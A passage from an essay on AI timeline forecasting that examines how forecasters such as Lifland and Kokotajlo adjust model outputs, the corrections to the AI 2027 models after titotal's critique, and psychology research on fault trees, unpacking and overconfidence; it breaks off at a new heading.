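Alexander's main target in that essay is the inference from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". He calls it the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy and says people used it for years to dismiss early dates for AI. His later essay on Cotra's model describes critics who noticed that the model could be wrong and concluded that they need not worry. But the model's median was about twenty years later than the dates that now seem likely. Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, makes the same point about planning in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and he expects some government ministers who see such a range to pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and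 carries on as if it won't.

Assuming that unknown factors would move the date later is reasonable for a forecast that lists steps, or for a model whose early probabilities are well above what other evidence supports. As a general rule, the assumption has no basis in probability theory, and it favours later dates, which require the least preparation.

### Obstacles the trend already contains

Kokotajlo had a further objection to adding delay. Cotra and Erdil thought his forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Habryka records Kokotajlo's reply that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, because people forget what can go wrong with each step, but not to forecasts made by extending a trend. For example, people don't usually halve the slope of Moore's law to allow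 for unexpected delays.

A trend already includes the delays that occurred while it was being measured. Suppose the time horizon would double every three months if nothing went wrong, but failed training runs, late chips and departing staff add a month to each doubling. Researchers then measure a doubling time of four months. The seven doublings in the invented model take 28 months, seven of them because of these delays. A forecaster who adds another seven months because things always go wrong has counted the same delays twice.

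The extra seven months would be justified if the obstacles were about to add two months to each doubling instead of one. The forecast would still be 35 months, but it would rest on a claim about the next few doublings. An obstacle that has never affected the trend, such as a first shortage of training data, could also justify a delay. Poor reasoning and alignment, which worried Halstead, have already reduced how much AI speeds up programmers, so the measured trend includes them. They justify a further delay only if their effect is about to grow.

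Kokotajlo's argument applies only to the part of a model that extends a trend. A forecaster who sets the required time horizon by imagining an AI at work can still easily forget part of the job. Kokotajlo also accepted the law for his own earliest scenarios, which he had built step by step. He could easily picture the milestone being reached in 2025, which was two years away, so he doubled the wait to four years and got a median of 2027.

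Double counting can also make a forecast too early. The time-horizon trend has become steeper, and a forecaster might count this twice, first to shorten the doubling time and then as evidence that each future doubling will be faster than the last.

### What makes an adjustment testable

Others can correct a discount only if its author gives its size in a usable form. A shift in the median is not enough. When Lifland moved a median from late 2030 to mid-2032, readers could not work out the fallback without also knowing the probability the model gave to mid-2032. Adjusted probabilities for two or more dates are better, and stating the trust and the fallback directly is better still. The form of the adjustment should also match the stated reason, such as less trust for a suspected coding error or a delay for a known missing step.

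The adjustment should also change some forecast that people can check before the milestone arrives. Ord and colleagues recommend this for disasters, because a model of rare catastrophes often implies something about smaller, more common accidents, which people can count. A timeline model can be checked against next year's measurements. If obstacles are about to lengthen the doubling time from four months to five, a time horizon of 16 hours will grow to about 84 hours in a year instead of 128. That gap is well within METR's twofold error bars, so a single measurement could not show which forecast was right. After two years the figures would be about 450 and 1,024 hours, which are just far enough apart to distinguish, but by then the unadjusted model would put the milestone only four months away. A forecaster who waits for the headline trend to confirm a delay may therefore find out too late,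 and should look for something closer to the stated cause, such as how much new models gain from extra computation when their developers have little new data to add.

The author should say in advance what would shrink the discount, and the formula then gives the amount. The forecaster in the earlier example has 80% trust in the model and a fallback of 20% by 2030. Suppose the model, if sound, gives an 80% chance that AI will pass some test by the end of 2027, and the fallback gives 30%. If AI passes by then, trust should rise to 91%. With the other figures unchanged, the forecast for 2030 rises to 66%, and the discount falls from ten points to about four. If it doesn't, trust drops to 53%, the forecast drops to 47%, and the discount grows to 23 points.

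This works even for unknown unknowns, which have no particular indicator of their own. They should sometimes make the model's short-term forecasts wrong, so a run of accurate forecasts is a reason to reduce the discount. A forecaster who would subtract ten points whether or not the short-term forecasts were accurate is not treating the discount as a chance that the model is wrong.

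## Sensitivity tests and the charge that models are tuned to an answer

A forecaster who wants to estimate the size of unknown errors can start with the errors already found. The AI 2027 timeline models are useful for this because outsiders checked them within months of publication, and their authors reported how far the corrections moved the forecast date.

### How far the corrections moved the date

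In May 2025, after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland added a table of seven changes to his paper with Jurkovic. The table gives each change's effect on Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder (SC).

| Change | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Faster-than-exponential growth less likely at first, more likely at long horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
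| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |
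| All seven together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The rows don't add up to the totals because Lifland estimated each effect from 5,000 simulated runs, which leaves errors of a month or two.

The largest change corrected an assumption that the authors hadn't noticed making. In the April version, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the corrected version, each doubling of the total research effort so far yields the same amount of progress, so a permanent doubling of research speed eventually adds only one doubling's worth of progress.

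A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models that June. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes a bug found because of the critique. The code calculated how much AI speeds up research at each point between the present (1.1 times the normal pace) and SC (8.5 times, on Lifland's median). The halfway figure was supposed to be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06, so the simulated AI sped up research far too early. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later.

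With the bug fixed and the May changes included, the time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift in the median was larger than any of the one- to two-year adjustments the forecasters had made to the medians in April.

The AI Futures Project's replacement model, released that December, moved the date even later. With every parameter at Lifland's median and a faster-than-exponential trend, the April time-horizon model had put SC in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The group attributed about two of the five years to AI speeding up research less before SC. It attributed about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, new parameter estimates, and counting the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had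 ignored. The five years already include the effects of the diminishing returns and the bug, so they can't be added to the 27 months.

Very little of the five-year shift came from observing AI progress. The group attributed 0.6 years of it to time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than expected, and said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

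### One assumption worth five years

These models' results depend most on whether they assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Lifland argues that it does, mainly because an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches. Lifland also thinks that an AI must learn many separate skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few new ones to go from hundred-year to five-hundred-year projects.

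When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one in December 2025, the forecast for coding automation moved five years later. The same change had delayed it by only 20 months in the April time-horizon model. That model's inputs help explain the difference. Going from a 15-minute horizon to ten working years requires 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. The shape of the trend alone therefore accounts for three years. The old model's exaggerated research speed-up shortened both times and hid much of this difference, so correcting it made the forecast more sensitive to the trend's shape.

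Changing one input at a time can also produce combinations that nobody believes. If each doubling takes a fraction d of the time of the one before, then

time until the horizon is infinite = length of the first doubling ÷ (1 − d).

With the April values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the formula gives 45 months. It doesn't include the starting horizon, and titotal objected that an AI limited to nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could already do 15-minute tasks. The AI Futures Project replied that doublings get shorter because the AI has become more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a fair answer, but it means that we learn little about the forecast from a sensitivity test that changes only the starting horizon.

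The data don't yet determine the shape of the trend. titotal drew six curves that each fit METR's measurements if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Five reach Lifland's required horizon of ten working years, at dates from mid-2026 to 2035, and the sixth levels off before reaching it. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that many different lines can fit the data.

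An output adjustment of 18 months is small compared with these differences, but it isn't meant to cover them. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a 90% chance to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to everything else, so the model's distribution already includes some runs with a steady trend. A forecaster who adds a delay because of the five-year gap counts the same doubt twice. Someone who thinks 10% is too low should raise it instead. If switching to a steady trend delays the date by five years, raising the 10% to 50% moves the average date two years later, which is more than Lifland's output adjustment.

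### Whether past corrections can serve as a base rate

Lifland has cited the April model's problems as a reason to keep adding time for unknown errors. One could use the size of past corrections to estimate how much to add. The corrections to the time-horizon model added 27 months to a 28-month wait, or 96%. The May changes to the benchmarks-and-gaps model added 15 months to a 44-month wait, or 34%. In December 2025, the new model's median with Lifland's parameters was about five years away, so the same percentages would add between 20 months and nearly five years. Lifland added 18 months, partly for data bottlenecks.

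A range that wide isn't much help, and it rests on less evidence than the number of corrections suggests. The bug, the diminishing returns and the biggest item in the December breakdown all concern one part of the model, how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. These faults are good evidence about that part but not much evidence about the others. The two models also share authors and much of their code, so they aren't independent cases.

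Nearly all the corrections made the date later. They continued to do so in August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues replaced an approximation that had become less accurate as AI began to speed up research and would have made coding automation look too close. This pattern is weaker evidence for adding a delay than it seems, because people look hardest for mistakes in results they find implausible. Readers who doubted that superhuman coders would arrive by 2027 had reason to look for errors that made the date too early, and an error that made it too late would have attracted less attention.

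The direction of the errors also depends on which models one counts. The AI Futures Project's reply to titotal gives two other examples of large errors. In one, correcting key parameters brings the date in Davidson's takeoff model forward from about 2040 to about 2030. In the other, the forecaster Ted Sanders used a median estimate for the running cost of transformative AI that was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought far too high. Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress erred in the same direction. A forecaster who took the base rate from these models would conclude that unknown errors make timelines too long.

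Errors of two to ten years have been common, so the record justifies a wide distribution. It justifies adding a delay only for a model that resembles the April model in the part that failed, and the December model was built to fix that part.

### A fitted date and a judged date

Because the forecasters were free to choose among inputs, critics made a more serious charge, that the forecasters had picked the ones that gave the answer they already believed. titotal's best-documented example concerns the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached the required score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation didn't use this curve and instead drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, September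 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

titotal at first accused the authors of leaving this out of the paper, then withdrew the accusation because a table does list the chosen ranges. The remaining complaint was that a reader would naturally assume the curve fed into the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have explained it better and paid titotal $500 for the mistakes the critique had uncovered. They did not agree that they should have used the curve. Lifland strongly favours letting forecasters adjust a parameter by intuition after looking at a quantitative estimate.

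The date from the fitted curve also depended on judgment, because an S-shaped curve needs a ceiling and the authors had assumed one of about 2.0 when the best AI score was about 0.6. When titotal let the computer choose the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving on the benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected that fit because known solutions already scored 1.0. The range on the authors' graph reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, so Lifland had good reason to use a wider range.

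By titotal's calculation, Lifland's chosen range had a substantially later median than the fitted curve. This delayed the forecast, which is some evidence against the charge that Lifland was steering towards 2027. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's. The substitution shows that the result depended on judgment more than the paper made clear, but it isn't evidence that both forecasters were pushing the forecast in the same direction.

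Another critic said that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent without realising. He also hesitated to add a prominent warning about how much the forecast relied on judgment, because some readers might then dismiss it completely. He admitted that this concern could be motivated reasoning. Lifland and Jurkovic added the warning that December, writing that judgment is unavoidable because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

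titotal drew a stronger conclusion, that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little behind them. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, praises the technical critique but finds titotal much too confident about this philosophical point. Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, who makes some assumption about when AI will arrive whether or not they write it down. Even so, this is an argument for using the best forecast available, whatever it is. It gives no reason to think that a model with intuitively chosen inputs is more accurate than the intuition alone.

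### One spreadsheet, two dates

Yudkowsky made the charge against a different model in a discussion under Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Kokotajlo had said that his early forecasts built on Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave about 2030 with his inputs and 2050 with hers. Yudkowsky replied that if the same framework produces 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that he started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to match it.

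This would take little searching in the invented model from the first section. Its nine combinations of inputs give waits from 15 to 54 months, and at least one comes within six months of any wait in that range that the author already believed in. An author who searched for that combination would have learned nothing from the model about the date, even if the equations were sound.

Kokotajlo remembered his intuitions shifting as he played with the model and didn't think the intuition had come first, though he found it hard to be sure about cause and effect. He accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he embraced this. He saw a model as a tool for stating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions, which still play a central role, and he promised to emphasize this more in future.

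The dates give his account some support. According to the AI Futures Project, in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the project translates into a median of about 2050. By that November, after Cotra had circulated her draft, he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. But GPT-3 also came out that year, so it is another possible cause of the change. His view also probably shifted by less than twenty years, because a point of no return could arrive before human-level AI does.

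Yudkowsky's argument depends on the word "equally". Cotra's framework could produce either date, but the inputs for 2050 included a slow rate of algorithmic progress, which later measurements contradicted. Her critics could identify the wrong number only because she had published her inputs as well as a date. Without such measurements, though, Yudkowsky was right that the framework gave little reason to prefer one date to the other.

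### Whether the scenario or the model came first

It is fairly clear that the date in AI 2027 came before the published models. The authors began drafting the scenario in early 2024 and set it in 2027 because that had been Kokotajlo's median since December 2022. Kokotajlo later said that he based this median on arguments about training AI to work independently for longer, together with a very crude version of what became the benchmarks-and-gaps model. METR's study of time horizons, which the published models rely on, didn't appear until March 2025.

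The published models therefore can't have produced the scenario's date. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, whereas the authors had copied the computing power forecasts more or less directly into the story. Habryka described the timelines model as something like a rough sanity check. Kokotajlo called that somewhat accurate, but thought it undersold how much the modelling had shaped the authors' views as they worked on both together.

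The modelling did move Kokotajlo's median to 2028 before publication. He and his co-authors considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take too much work for little benefit. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, written by one of them, explains that a footnote on the scenario's front page said it depicted roughly their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 seem implausible.

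That is a weak test. The April models had medians from 2027 to 2032 depending on the forecaster, with intervals that began in 2025 or 2026, so 2027 would have remained plausible under almost any inputs the authors were likely to choose. Only a very different result would have counted against the scenario. The date is best read as Kokotajlo's judgment, and the model as a check that it didn't conflict badly with the trends the authors knew about.

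### Choosing inputs without looking at the result

By 2026, Lifland and colleagues were trying not to look at the model's results while choosing parameters for the August update, to guard against tuning. They reported one exception, for the uplift method, where Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before setting the parameters. Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The exception matters because they gave this method more weight than their other two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

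Easy arithmetic also makes it harder to choose parameters without knowing what date they will produce. In the simplified version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts coding automation in the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo said he hadn't done the sum in his head, and there's no reason to doubt him, but anyone who knows the model well will have a rough idea of the date a five-month doubling time implies.

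Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was itself an adjustment. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied about 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually capable model. He chose a longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both felt that uplift was growing more slowly. At 3.5 months per doubling, the same doublings take 15 months instead of 21. Adjusting this input therefore delayed the simplified forecast by six months, while the adjustment he published to the output in the same update was one month.

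Lifland had tried a stricter form of blinding for the December 2025 model. He estimated how much harder it is for AI to extend its time horizon from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, and then compared weeks with years. Only afterward did he work out what his answers implied for d, the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the one before. The first comparison implied a d of about 0.93 and the second about 0.7. If the first doubling took 5.5 months and the growth of effective compute didn't change, the horizon would become infinite after 79 months with the first value and 18 months with the second.

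Blinding had kept the forecast from influencing the estimates but had not produced a usable number. Lifland chose 0.92 because 0.7 fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. He told AXRP that he was conflicted about giving past data any weight in this choice, since his belief in an accelerating trend had never depended on it. The choice was reasonable, and he published the estimates that supported other values, so readers can see how much room the blind stage left for preference.

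### Adjusting for other people

Some adjustments are based on who makes the forecasts, not on evidence about AI. In 2021, when his median was about 2060, Lifland applied a general rule that people who work on AI and AI safety are "biased toward / selected for short timelines". The reasoning is sound, though limited. Someone who expects AI in 2035 is more likely to join the field than someone who expects it in 2100, so people in the field would, on average, expect AI sooner than equally informed people outside it.

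The correction can be large. If informed people's forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and only the earliest third of them join the field, the average forecast within the field will be about 2034. Correcting for this selection means adding 16 years. But if people in the field expect AI sooner because they have studied it more, adding all 16 years discards knowledge as well as bias. Lifland didn't record how many years he added, or what share of the difference he attributed to selection.

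Three years later, in mid-2024, the same community influenced him in the opposite direction. His median fell from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have heard good arguments from them. But if he was moved only by how many of them agreed, he should still have applied his earlier discount, because they were self-selected in the way he used to correct for.

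The AI Futures Project handled a similar case more carefully in April 2026. Some researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than it did. The project gave this a little weight and explained why. If nobody at the companies had expected coding automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it would happen by then, so the fact that some did expect it had to count slightly in its favour.

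Kokotajlo's 2021 post *Taboo "Outside View"* lists the many things that people in his circle called taking the outside view, including using base rates, extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The list also includes correcting for bias, such as lengthening one's timeline because the community attracts people who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo objected that forecasting research had found good evidence for using base rates, and people were treating it as support for everything else on the list. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the actual method.

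Kokotajlo's own adjustment of December 2025 falls short of that advice. He moved every date a year later, partly, he said, because he felt he should "err on the side of caution". Caution could mean avoiding a prediction that will look foolish if the predicted AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, or it could mean being ready in time, which would call for preparing for an earlier date. Both concerns are reasons to act or speak differently, but they don't affect when AI will arrive. If he meant that forecasts like his usually turn out too early, that would be a base rate, and he could have said which forecasts he was counting.

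### Evidence of tuning and evidence of learning

A reader of Alexander's essay on Cotra's model suggested that social pressure had settled her forecast date in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have changed other inputs to keep the date respectable. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had so little published data to choose from. The reader replied that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she must have had other inputs to adjust. The reader conceded that the suspicion is very hard to disprove.

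The charge is easier to test by looking for compensating changes, because an author who is tuning a model will respond to a correction that moves the date by changing something else to move it back. Between April and December 2025, while corrections were pushing the AI 2027 date later, Lifland raised the probability of faster-than-exponential growth from 45% to about 90%, which pushed it earlier. If the trend's shape moves the date by five years, as in Kokotajlo's test, this change offset more than two years of delay on average. Lifland also made the acceleration slightly gentler, which pushed the date later.

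The stated reason was the argument about infinite horizons, which the authors say they hadn't thought through in April. Even with the offset, SC arrived five years later than before with median parameters. That is good evidence that the authors weren't defending 2027. It is weaker evidence against tuning towards 2030 or so, because Kokotajlo's own forecast was around that date by late 2025.

Results that the author didn't want are more informative, provided the author then accepts them. Lifland has moved his forecast in both directions to follow his models, and Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the December model over his own intuition. Kokotajlo's earlier move from 2027 to 2028 is harder to interpret because he may already have been inclined to agree with the model. In February 2025 he named the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason for the move, then added that it probably convinced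 him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions.

A model can also fit data that its authors never checked. titotal ran the April model backwards and found that it implied much slower AI progress in 2022, when AI gave researchers hardly any help, than Jurkovic's own estimates allowed. The bug caused much of this discrepancy. After the AI Futures Project fixed it, the accelerating version matched past time horizons much better, while the steady version matched them worse. The authors said they had been lucky, since they hadn't run this test before publishing, which also means they can't have tuned the model to pass it. But the test covers only past progress, and titotal's six curves show that many different futures are compatible with the same past.

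The authors could settle more of this by recording every run, including the inputs they tried and dropped, and by having one person choose the inputs and another run the model. FutureSearch came close to separating those roles in April 2025, when it put its own inputs into the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Its median was January 2032, about three years later than Lifland's December 2028. The equations were the same, so the difference came from the inputs, and it is about twice the 18 months that Lifland added to the output.

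## Experiments on how people adjust forecasts and estimate what is missing

In the model that Lifland and FutureSearch shared, Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unnamed obstacles and FutureSearch allowed 14.7. Nobody can check either number yet, but psychologists have studied this kind of judgment in the laboratory, where they can give people an incomplete list and know what is missing from it.

### Causes removed from a list

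The best-known experiment used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment, which the three researchers ran in 1978. A group of 93 students saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw diagrams with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

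Someone who sees the shorter diagram should count the missing causes under "other". The last column of the table shows how large "other" would then be, based on the estimates of people who saw the full diagram.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the short diagram | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
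| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students raised "other" by 16% of the necessary amount in one case and 28% in a second. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, raised it by 41%, though only 13 saw the full diagram and 16 saw the short one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern. In that experiment, people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little for the missing causes, but came closer than people who knew less.

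The students gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left out. A timeline model has no fixed total to divide, so an overlooked obstacle makes the forecast too early. A second experiment by Slovic and colleagues is closer to that situation. People who saw a shortened diagram judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely than did people who saw the full one.

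These results suggest that a catch-all allowance set by intuition will usually be too small, but forecasters can't use them to work out how much to add. The mechanics' estimate for "other" was about half the consistent answer, and doubling Lifland's allowance on that basis would make it 11 months. But the size of the shortfall depends on which branches the researchers removed. By the mechanics' own estimates, the three missing branches caused 38% of failures. If only mischief had been missing, the consistent answer would have been 8.5%, leaving little to underestimate. The researchers knew what was missing because they had the full diagram, but nobody has one for AI development.

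The experiment also compared the groups' estimates with each other, not with repair records. It therefore shows that people's estimates depend on the list they see, but not which list led to more accurate estimates.

### Causes added to a list

Naming the parts of an event has the opposite effect. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others, given the same category split into three parts, gave 22% for heart attack, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

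Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how much evidence for it comes to mind, and

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Splitting a description into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its total support. Suppose a forecaster has 6 units of support for "automated coding arrives by 2030" and 4 for "something delays it", and so judges the chance of arrival to be 60%. If the forecaster splits the delay into war, regulation, a data shortage and everything else, with support of 2, 2, 2 and 3, the total for delay becomes 9 and the chance of arrival drops to 40%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

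The same mechanism would have raised the 60% forecast if the forecaster had left "something delays it" as a single item and unpacked early arrival into separate routes, such as an investment boom, better algorithms and AI-assisted research. This adds to the case against one-sided lists like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

People might take a named cause as a hint that the experimenter thinks it important. To rule out this explanation, the researchers asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could take a random digit for a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

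Doctors make the same error with diagnoses. In a later experiment, Tversky, Koehler and two colleagues gave hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses assigned "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others saw three more named diagnoses, and assigned those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The task resembles a forecaster's choice between a catch-all allowance and a list of specific obstacles, though the doctors had the advantage of having seen many such patients.

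The itemised total can be the more accurate one. Mortality figures in *Facts vs. Fears* imply that about 92% of American deaths were from disease, so the people who considered natural causes separately were much closer to the truth. Itemising helped because people were otherwise underestimating a very common event.

People tend to overestimate rare events, however. The same chapter gives people's average estimates of yearly deaths from 41 causes. For the ten rarest, which include botulism, fireworks and tornadoes, the estimates add up to about 1,800 deaths, against an actual total of about 200. For heart disease, the average estimate was about 24,000 and the actual number was 738,000. A forecaster who lists many unlikely disruptions and gives each a few per cent is therefore more likely to inflate the total than one who lists a few likely obstacles. Slovic and colleagues point out that just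 discussing a remote hazard can also make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence, because it becomes easier to imagine.

Tversky and Koehler found less inflation when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A forecaster could ask in how many of 100 similar worlds a war would delay AI by two years, instead of asking for the probability of that delay. This rewording takes no extra effort, but it may not help with an event that has no real frequency to think about.

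### Equal shares and the form of the question

The number of items on a list may also influence people's estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. In their five studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some.

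Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that the wording of a question can produce the effect even without a list. Asking whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and pulls answers towards one half. Asking instead which day will be hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, pulls them towards one seventh. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans, after registering in advance what would count as success. They found the effect in most of the tests, though it was weaker, and called the replication mostly successful. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

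Some students must have failed to think of the missing causes, because a pull towards equal shares can't fully explain their answers to the fault-tree question. On the full diagram, "other" and the three branches later removed were four of seven items, so equal shares would give them a combined 57%. On the short diagram, "other" was one of four items, or 25%. Students who ignored everything they knew about cars and split the total equally would therefore have differed by 32 points between the two diagrams. The actual difference was 33 points, even though the students' answers were far from equal.

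The benchmarks-and-gaps model behind AI 2027 had seven gaps, including one for unnamed obstacles, so an equal share for each would be 14%. The three forecasts' allowances for unnamed obstacles averaged about that much. Three forecasts are too few to show that the length of the list influenced the forecasters, who were also estimating months rather than probabilities. Anyone setting such an allowance can check for this influence by splitting one named gap in two, or merging two, and seeing whether the allowance still feels right.

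The units of the answer can matter even more than the list. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues reprint, people who estimated how many of every 100,000 heart attack patients die gave an average of about 13,000. Others estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies, and their answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. The recorded figure was 16,250. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to "add a year" may not agree with the change this implies in the probability for 2030. Working out the adjustment in both years and probability would reveal any conflict.

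### How much to widen a range

Some forecasters widen a model's distribution instead of moving it. Laboratory results give a rough idea of how much people's intuitive ranges need to be widened. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with varied groups, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, the ranges should have been 1.8 to 3.5 times as wide.

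Experts have done badly too. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Because all seven were predicting the same embankment, their misses are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones. AI forecasters who read the same papers and use the same trend could also all make the same mistake.

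Teaching people about overconfidence helped only a little. After a 20-minute lecture on probability, people gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher on about a third of their answers, compared with more than half without the lecture. Only 83% of the answers given those odds after the lecture were right, but at least 98% should have been if the odds were accurate.

In 1978, reviewers of a large American study of nuclear reactor accidents were certain that its error ranges were too narrow, but said they couldn't tell by how much. Many people who adjust AI timeline models are in the same position. The factor of 1.8 to 3.5 from laboratory experiments is a poor guide to how much they should widen their ranges, because it comes mainly from people answering questions outside their expertise. It also applies only to intuitive ranges that the modeller has not already widened.

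### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason for overriding a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, because a broken leg is too rare for it to include but is easy to verify and almost certainly settles the question.

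In his book, Meehl also reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would respond to treatment. In nearly all of them, the statistical predictions were at least as accurate as the experts'. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, statistical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts' predictions in only 6% to 16%.

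Experts who can see a formula's answer and override it tend to find too many exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that clinicians' overrides did more harm than good. To see why this happens so easily, suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses its answer in 20 of them. If the expert picks those cases no better than chance, 16 right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right, which lowers the score from 80 to 68. To break even, the expert would have to correct 10 mistakes in those 20 cases, two and a half times as many as expected by chance.

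Few of the reasons forecasters have given for adjusting AI timelines are broken legs. An example of a broken leg would be a government order halting all large training runs. Nobody knows how much Lifland's data bottleneck will slow progress, so it isn't a broken leg, and neither is a general feeling that things take longer than planned.

Statisticians, however, had fitted Meehl's formulas to hundreds of people whose outcomes they knew, whereas no one has fitted a timeline model to the arrival of an automated coder. The studies show that tested formulas beat experts, but a timeline model is mostly an expert's judgment written as equations. Writing the judgment down may still help, since Robyn Dawes found in the 1970s that even crude formulas that gave every factor equal weight often beat experts, partly because a formula treats every case the same way. But those formulas worked because people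 already knew which factors mattered and in which direction. AI timeline forecasters disagree even about whether each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last.

### Asking for a reason

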